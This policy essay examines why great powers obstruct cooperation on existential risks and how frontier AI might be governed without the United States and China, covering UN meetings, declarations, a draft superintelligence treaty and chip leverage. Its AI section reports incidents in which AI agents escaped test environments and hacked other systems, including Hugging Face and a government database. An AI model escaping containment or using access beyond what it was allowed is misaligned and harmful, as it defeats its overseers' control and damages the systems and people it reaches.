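A great power's support isn't sufficient in a weakest-link problem either. Both superpowers backed the campaign to eradicate smallpox, but its success depended on Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred in 1977. Barrett puts the extra cost of eradication at roughly $100 million and the benefits at about $1.35 billion a year. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* (Resources), he doubts that the world could repeat the achievement, because Somalia's government fell in 1991 and nobody has been able to finish eradicating polio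 in places such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Great powers can also be the weak link. The Soviet Union supported eradication, yet its weapons programme could produce up to 90 tonnes of weaponised smallpox, according to Jebari and Adler.

Asteroid defence is the easiest of these problems. Barrett imagines astronomers discovering that an asteroid will destroy humanity in 25 years. A country will pay for a deflection mission by itself if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, and this would be true of any country that can afford a mission, because it would otherwise be destroyed. The other great powers could refuse to contribute without endangering anyone.

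One state's effort is enough to protect everyone from an asteroid, but there are two complications. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, observes that governments may still do too little, because each capable state would prefer another to pay. That seems more likely while the threat is vague than after astronomers have found a particular asteroid. Jebari and Adler also cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that a deflection system could increase the risk of extinction if states didn't trust each other. A government that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it, and preventing this requires restraint from every state that has the technology.

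### Sears's explanation

The states whose refusal matters most for nuclear weapons could also lose their own populations. In his doctoral dissertation, Sears examines why great powers so often fail to treat such dangers as threats to humanity. He builds on securitization, in which leaders present something as a threat to survival and so justify extraordinary measures against it. In macrosecuritization, the threatened group is larger than a nation, and in Sears's cases it is all of humanity.

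Sears argues that great powers hold two competing views of danger, one in which humanity is under threat and states have to act together, and another in which a rival threatens the nation and the dangerous technology is a means of defence. When the second view prevails, they fear the rival more than the danger they share. Since no world body can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

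He uses three variables to explain which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade a government and its public, and what leaders believe about the threat. He applies the theory in case studies of the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

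The atomic case fits the theory well. The American nuclear monopoly had unsettled the balance of power, and Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a weapon in his rival's hands. The biological case has a simpler alternative explanation. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so it could support a ban without putting humanity ahead of the nation. Three cases, one of them unfinished, are also too few to separate the effects of three variables. The theory is most useful for deciding what to look for before negotiations start, such as whether leaders describe a technology mainly as a shared danger or as a race.

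Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work by arguing that timing also matters. When nuclear weapons were new, leaders disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies and alliances had come to depend on them.

The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that nuclear deterrence may make major wars rarer but lead to a far worse war when it eventually fails. Present-day citizens get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. A 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war amounts to about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term but 63 per cent over a century. A government could therefore keep its weapons out of concern for its own citizens, even if it didn't especially fear its rivals. Surveys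 fit this account, since many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also draw on ideas about time. They criticize earlier explanations for the failures on nuclear weapons and climate change as ad hoc, and stress that calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time may run out.

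### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed that governments adopt a security policy aimed at the survival of humankind. He warned that treating existential risks as national security matters could make them worse. A government that sees a dangerous technology as a source of national strength has a reason to build more of it.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also called *Existential security*, accept that Sears's work was valuable but worry about how powerful states would use the idea. Humanity can't speak for itself, so somebody has to decide what threatens it and which emergency measures are justified, and the strongest states are best placed to do this. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. They also point out that a risk, unlike an immediate threat,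 can be distant and uncertain, so security measures against risks have no obvious limit.

They cite no case of a state abusing this particular idea, but there are close precedents. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by citing the danger of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects everyone, but it also preserves the advantage of the five states it exempts.

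These precedents are a reason to ask whether a rule made in humanity's name also restricts the states that wrote it, though they don't show that the dangers are imaginary. A rule that exempts the strongest of those states may still reduce the risk. But other states will reasonably suspect that it serves the exempt states' power, and some will be less willing to obey it, which would reduce *e* in the formula.

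### Bostrom's case for stronger world governance

A more radical response is to end the exemption by creating a world authority that can bind every state. Bostrom's paper is the best-known argument for the benefits of such an authority, though he does not conclude that the world should create one.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban the materials or keep the method secret, but many cities would probably be destroyed anyway.

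Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
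- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national security interests.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. His argument therefore covers many disasters from which humanity could recover, and existential risk alone supports a narrower case for a world authority.

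The powers a world authority would need depend on the danger. If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, every state would need extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and the authority might have to compel reluctant states to adopt it. If the danger came from states, domestic surveillance would help much less. Bostrom's example is a world in which nuclear-armed submarines are easy to find and missile launches are hard to detect. Striking first might be the only way to survive, so mutual fear could push both sides towards war. An effective world authority could order the weapons dismantled and inspect every country to make sure nobody rebuilt them.

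*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but the risk depends on how many of them have the means. If one person in ten million would do it and a thousand people have the necessary skill and equipment, the expected number of attackers is 0.0001. If a hundred million people have them, it is ten. The objection is therefore reassuring only while the most dangerous technologies remain difficult to use. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

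Bostrom's strongest argument is that a world authority might come too late if governments wait for a black ball to appear before building one, because international agreements can take decades and there might be only days to act. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

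### Whether world governance is likely

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies, argue that some form of world governance will probably emerge anyway, and they find support for this prediction in the three main schools of international relations. They define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, can settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a union of sovereign states.

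Some realists concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made separate states too dangerous. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that either civilisation would be destroyed or a world empire would hold a nuclear monopoly. The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable because people and nations struggle for recognition as equals, and only a world state can guarantee that recognition. He guesses it will take about 200 years. Many liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to bind states together until war becomes practically impossible, as it has among members of the European Union.

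The agreement is weaker than it looks because these writers predict different systems for incompatible reasons, and other members of the same schools disagree with them. Mearsheimer, for instance, argues that states won't surrender their security to an institution and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern forces can project power across oceans far better than the British Empire could. That makes conquest somewhat less implausible, but it doesn't address Mearsheimer's argument that states won't join peacefully.

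Their evidence on timing is also weak. They note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, and that states created many new institutions in roughly the same period. But most of the rise in trade came before the 2008 financial crisis, and several of those institutions have since lost members or money. Even if Wendt is right, a world state could come too late. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. If the risk were the same next century, the chance of catastrophe within 200 years would be about 31 per cent.

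Jebari and Adler are more persuasive about why such a system would help. This is partly true by their definition, because a system that prevents war also prevents wars that cause extinction. But they also answer the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that a world government would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the United States, because it would be responsible for about twenty times as many people. They reply that most of the benefit would come from ending the rivalry that drives states to build dangerous weapons quickly and carelessly. This is a good answer for arms races but a weaker one for natural dangers such as asteroids.

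### Tyranny and the problem of who would build it

A world authority strong enough to disarm a great power could also oppress everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology or a narrow interest group captured such an authority, political progress might end for good, because no outside country would remain to show that people could live differently. Permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so any estimate of the remaining risk has to include it.

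Suppose the original existential risk this century is 10 per cent, and that a world authority would remove four fifths of it but add a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The total would be about 7 per cent. An ordinary rule with *e* at 0.5 would leave a risk of 9.5 per cent if *g* were 0.9, but only 6 per cent if *g* were 0.2. With these invented numbers, the world authority is the better choice only when great powers cause more than about 40 per cent of the danger. Great powers would also have to give up the most on risks where their share is that large.

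Safeguards might reduce the chance of tyranny. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems that nobody can use without permission from several independent bodies. Daniel Deudney rejects a world state and, in Jebari and Adler's account, proposes that several separate authorities share control over the most destructive weapons, so that none could use them alone. This would protect against tyranny much better than giving one government all the weapons, but the nuclear powers would still have to give up sole control of their arsenals.

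It is hard to see who could create such an authority. If great powers had to consent, each would apply the participation condition and could refuse, just as any permanent member of the Security Council can already block an amendment to the UN Charter by not ratifying it. Barrett saw little interest among governments in ceding sovereignty to a world government. Even the European Union, the most advanced example of voluntary integration, lets its members leave.

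The alternative is for one state to impose the authority. Bostrom notes that, for the limited purpose of preventing devastation, one superpower would suffice in theory if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. But that superpower would be exempt, because no rival could restrain it. Trying to win that position could also start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent, especially if nuclear-armed rivals expected to lose their independence.

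More modest proposals leave states in place. Lewis-Jones recommends that the great powers restore relations and move towards "common security", in which rivals treat each other's safety as part of their own. Thomson proposes a treaty on the non-proliferation of existential risk, and expects the permanent members to have a growing interest in it because other states could otherwise acquire the means to coerce them. This makes his treaty more feasible than a world government. But if the treaty copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty too closely, it would mainly restrict other states and leave most of *g* untouched.

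Bostrom also lists narrower measures against engineered pandemics, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Most states could adopt these measures without a great power's permission. Doing so would immediately reduce the danger from their own laboratories, but a determined attacker could still go to a country that had not adopted them.

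## Governing frontier AI when the United States and China hold back

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models could pose an existential risk, mainly because someone could use one to develop a biological weapon or people could lose control of a system more capable than they are. Since most of the danger would start in two countries, *g* in the formula for remaining risk is very high, and rules that bound only other countries would leave most of the risk in place. Many governments asked for international rules in 2026 anyway.

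### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France called a meeting on frontier AI while chairing the UN Security Council in September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

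Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists requests from the heads of three AI companies who spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common safety tests and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. He worried more than the others about a few companies controlling the technology.

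These companies have a commercial reason to want common standards, which would bind their competitors too. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs partly for the same reason. This motive helps explain why the AI companies asked for shared tests and reporting rather than a halt, though their warnings may still be sincere.

The American government opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that fears about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This was settled policy, since Kratsios had already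 said at a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Because these statements came before any treaty negotiations, they are good evidence of American interests regardless of how a negotiation turns out.

China's position is harder to classify. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework based on broad consensus. He also condemned exclusive technology blocs and said every country should be free to choose its AI suppliers, according to Xinhua's report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China promoted.

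China would lose little from anything Fu proposed. A framework based on consensus would give China something close to a veto, and free choice of suppliers helps Chinese companies sell abroad. Shang and Tan (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that Russia went further and said states should decide controls on AI at the national level. China, Russia and the United States could each veto a binding measure in the Council, and only the United States has openly opposed the idea of one.

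### What other governments have signed

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published an appeal, printed in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). France hosted a second group in November, and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the result. Singapore and Britain have proposed two further agreements, which have not yet been made.

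| Text | Date | Who signed | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | No |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No |
| UN framework convention (Singapore's idea) | Raised 26 September 2026 | Nobody yet | It would bind states that joined |
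| Manchester Compact (Britain's proposal) | Announced 30 November 2026 | Nobody yet | Undecided, but G20 declarations do not |

The Call's signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the Security Council's permanent members. It calls on companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a model crosses a danger threshold. A promise to explore an institution commits a government to very little, although some press coverage described this as a demand for binding oversight.

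The Paris Declaration has fewer signatories but is more detailed. Britain, France and Japan signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which is important because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to publish test results in a common format. But no Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and leaves safety standards to national authorities, so an American company would still answer mainly to the American government.

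Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He suggested considering a framework convention instead, in which states first agree on principles and set up institutions, and negotiate specific limits later in protocols. Governments did this for ozone, signing a convention with no limits on CFCs in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The approach worked less well for climate, where the United States joined the 1992 convention but then rejected the Kyoto Protocol. A framework convention is easier for a great power to join because it requires so little of it, but joining is weak evidence that the power will accept the limits that follow.

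Britain will take its proposal, the Manchester Compact, to the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The British prime minister's office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text.

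The UN already has two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel is now working even though a great power voted against it, but the United States had little to lose because the panel cannot give orders to anyone. Secretary-General António Guterres wants the two bodies to lead to common safety baselines and a risk framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States have not agreed to negotiate such a framework.

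### The American-Chinese talks

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has made at the UN. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start the first official dialogue on AI since May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

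Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week before the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, he still described the two countries as competitors for supremacy. In the year's diplomacy, the two countries have therefore agreed on a way to warn each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

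The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Chinese leaders that it was an accident. But the channel does not limit what either country may build. It also does not help much with verification, because a government secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

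The most detailed proposal for going further is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task, and the institute thinks that building it with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable AI. Other countries could join, and everyone could keep using existing models that are considered safe.

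The draft measures training by the total number of calculations a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, so the ban would apply at about a twentieth of that amount. The draft would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods, because they would let developers reach dangerous capabilities without crossing the threshold.

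Verification relies on chips, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised ones and only a few factories can make them. Coalition members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor its use. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ relevant calculations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so small hidden clusters would not matter much unless someone connected many of them. Hidden research is much harder to detect, because a few people can do it without a large building. The draft proposes interviews, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which would probably catch a big programme sooner than a small one.

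Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and could end with sabotage or military attacks on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. The coalition could plausibly threaten a small state in this way, but threatening either of its two leaders would risk nuclear war. The United States and China would have to rely on the same incentive as the Cold War treaties, in which each side complies because the other would otherwise resume building.

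If the agreement worked, it would do well on all three tests, since it would bind the great powers, bind others and remove most of the risk from new models. It resembles the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe in nuclear non-proliferation, except that the two leading powers would also restrict themselves. But the political will does not exist, even according to the draft. The American government would have to abandon the lead that Trump has promised to keep, and China would have to stop while it is behind. A successful secret project in either country could also be decisive, so the agreement is much closer to complete nuclear disarmament than to the partial limits that superpowers have accepted.

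An agreement looser than a halt might be more realistic. The two governments could, for example, require outside tests before the riskiest training runs and let each other check that the tests took place. Each government would give up less, so it might gain less by cheating. The agreement would also reduce the risk less, and it would depend on the tests detecting danger in time.

### Whether racing serves the great powers

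In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the reasons given for an American race to build superintelligence also show that the race would be self-defeating. Their argument supports the proposal, which looks hopeless if each great power's interest is to build superintelligence first. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival about to lose the race might attack rather than accept defeat. Both sides would also have less time to make their systems safe, and whoever controlled the winning system could escape democratic limits on power.

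In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to use cyberattacks or worse to sabotage a state that approaches such a lead. They think this threat alone could deter a race, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. That seems optimistic, because states can see a missile launch but may not know when a rival's AI project has become dangerous.

Governments could disagree about their interests in the same race because they estimate the chance of catastrophe differently. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing it −10, while mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. A catastrophe reduces each state's total by 100. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. A cautious government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one state builds alone and 15 per cent if both race. A confident government thinks these chances are 2 and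 4 per cent.

| What happens | Payoff in the confident government's view | Payoff in the cautious government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It builds and the rival holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| It holds back and the rival builds | −11.8 | −19 |
| Both race | −4 | −15 |

The confident government does better by building whether or not its rival builds, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The cautious government wants to hold back if its rival does, and would race only out of fear that the rival won't. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In this example, a government moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma when it puts the chance of catastrophe from building alone above about 5.5 per cent.

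Agreement is much easier in a trust dilemma, because neither side is tempted to cheat and verification only has to reassure each that the other is complying. But both governments have to see the danger as great enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. If one is confident and the other cautious, the confident one still gains by cheating, so the agreement needs the threat of retaliation.

This gives non-binding work some practical value. Shared test results, incident reports and the UN panel's findings could change how leaders estimate the danger, and so what they think their interests are. There was little sign of this in Washington in late 2026. China has its own reasons to keep going. In the same week as his UN speech, Balakrishnan said that China missed the industrial revolution, associates this with a century of humiliation, and does not intend to miss the next one.

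The case against racing also assumes that governments decide whether to race. AI companies and their investors would receive much of the money from winning, while everyone would bear the risk. A government that decided racing was against the national interest would still have to overrule some of its country's most valuable companies, and might fail.

### Market access and the European Union

Other governments can start governing frontier AI without the United States and China, because American AI companies want to sell abroad. The European Union has the strongest legal powers to use this leverage. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from those models and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

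Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The largest fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which it might simply pay if it were competing for a prize it valued in trillions. The threat of losing access to a market of some 450 million people would be much stronger.

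The participation condition applies here to companies instead of states. A developer will obey the European rules if obeying costs less than leaving the European market. It may then apply the same rules elsewhere, since testing one model once is cheaper than training a separate European version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The same mechanism would have made American ships meet the IMO's fuel standard in Rotterdam.

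The mechanism is less reliable for AI than for ships. A ship has to enter the port, but a developer can release a model in the United States first and in Europe later or never. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty over European rules. Withholding a model would deprive Europeans of a useful product without reducing the danger from the model.

The first serious test may be close. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers think the law's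 research exemption covers this kind of testing.

The outcome of that legal argument will matter more than the size of any fine. The AI Act was written mainly for products on the market, and it exempts military uses. But a system that escaped human control while its developer was testing it in the laboratory would be just as dangerous as one already on the market. If the Commission can regulate such testing, it can affect the most dangerous stage of development in another country. Otherwise, a company could keep its most capable model for internal use and have few obligations under EU law.

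The American government could also intervene, as it did over shipping. In December 2025 it threatened to restrict European companies, including SAP and Spotify, in retaliation for European digital rules. The EU has a much larger market than most of the states that faced American threats in the shipping dispute, but it depends on the United States for defence, and its 27 governments may disagree about how much retaliation to accept. If the Commission enforced a decision despite open American threats, and that decision changed how companies tested models everywhere, it would be some of the best evidence yet that other states can constrain a great power's industry.

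### The chip supply chain

A few middle powers have more direct leverage, because nobody can make the best AI chips without them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, South Korean firms supply most of their high-speed memory, and Japan provides essential chemicals and equipment. In principle, these governments could allow sales only to countries whose AI developers accepted inspections.

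The Netherlands has signed both the Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris Declaration. Japan has signed only the Paris Declaration, and South Korea has signed neither. None of the three has proposed withholding chips or machines to enforce safety rules. They rely on American military protection, and ASML's most advanced machines need a light source made in California, so the United States could also stop their supply. The Dutch government has kept these machines from China since 2019, largely at American urging. So far the supply chain has mainly given the United States leverage over China.

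The United States is also drawing these countries closer through Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain group that it leads and whose first members included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, a senior American official presented a declaration on AI opportunity and urged governments not to treat AI mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

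A cut-off would have limited effects even if the suppliers agreed on one. It would slow the growth of computing power, but the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. It would also speed up the search for substitutes, so each use of this leverage weakens the next. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators widely expect further American restrictions to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

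Pressure through markets and chips requires less from the great powers than a treaty would, because they only have to tolerate it. It can bind their companies, though not their armed forces or intelligence agencies, and it is quite likely to change what developers and customers in other countries do. Its effect on the total risk is probably modest as long as the most dangerous work happens in laboratories in the United States and China. Outside tests and incident reports could still catch some failures early, wherever the developer is based.

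### Preparing for a crisis

If neither persuasion nor pressure is enough, supporters of stronger rules could prepare them now and wait for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing starts to look too damaging.

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 supports the argument up to a point, since it quickly led to a duty to warn other countries, but limits on the dangerous activity came later and were weaker. The Soviet Union at first kept the accident secret, and neighbouring countries learned of it from their own radiation detectors. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which both superpowers signed. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it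 relies on states reviewing each other's reports instead of compulsory inspections.

AI diplomacy looked similar in 2026. The July hack and other incidents helped bring about the Council meeting, the Call and the Paris Declaration, all of which emphasized incident reporting. The United States and China agreed to warn each other, but the United States still refused to accept global rules. Incidents of this size evidently do much more to make governments want information about AI than to make great powers want limits on it.

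A larger disaster might change more, but only if it came early enough, and left enough intact, for governments to act on it, and if they agreed about its cause. If an AI system shut down a country's electricity, leaders might conclude that AI was dangerous. They might equally conclude that a rival had attacked them and that they needed better AI of their own. The United States reacted similarly to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, by spending far more on missiles and science.

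All of these conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a serious warning has a 40 per cent chance of coming before an irreversible disaster, and the great powers have a 50 per cent chance of responding to it with rules. If those rules halve the risk, preparing for the crisis reduces the expected risk by only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting for a crisis is a poor main plan, though it may be a good backup.

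Governments can prepare cheaply, and without needing anything from the great powers in advance, by drafting treaty texts, agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, and funding research into how to monitor chips without exposing secrets. The institution that the Call recommends exploring could help by bringing states together when a model crossed a threshold, before anyone was hurt. Its members would still have to decide what to do, and the United States and China could still refuse. On the three tests, preparation achieves nothing until a crisis comes, but after one it could bind great powers more tightly than pressure from other states would.

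### Whether governments can afford to wait

Waiting is harmful if AI becomes harder to restrain over time. Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, but developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power required halves about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen. The draft agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4's training used. At the eight-month rate, a run of that size in three years would achieve as much as one about 23 times larger does today, so the limit would permit a model of about GPT-4's level. After six years, it would permit a model that would take about 500 times the limit to train today.

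That is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs. Without such a ban, a verification system that monitors a few hundred large data centres today might eventually have to monitor a very large number of small ones. As more people became able to train a dangerous model, the problem would look less like an arms race between two powers and more like engineered pandemics, where safety depends on the country with the weakest controls.

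Political resistance could also grow, as it did with nuclear weapons, because armies, companies and public services that come to depend on advanced AI will lose more from restrictions. This raises *c* in the participation condition.

Some changes make governance easier. According to the Center on International Cooperation, only five delegations mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches four years ago, compared with 128 in 2026. Monitoring methods may improve, and more visible failures could make voters and leaders more cautious. Governments face a trade-off because political will seems to be growing while physical control over the technology is probably shrinking. Measures that keep later options open therefore deserve priority. For instance, a register of large chip clusters does not limit research, but governments that had one could enforce a limit within months of agreeing on it.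 Governments without one would first have to find the chips.
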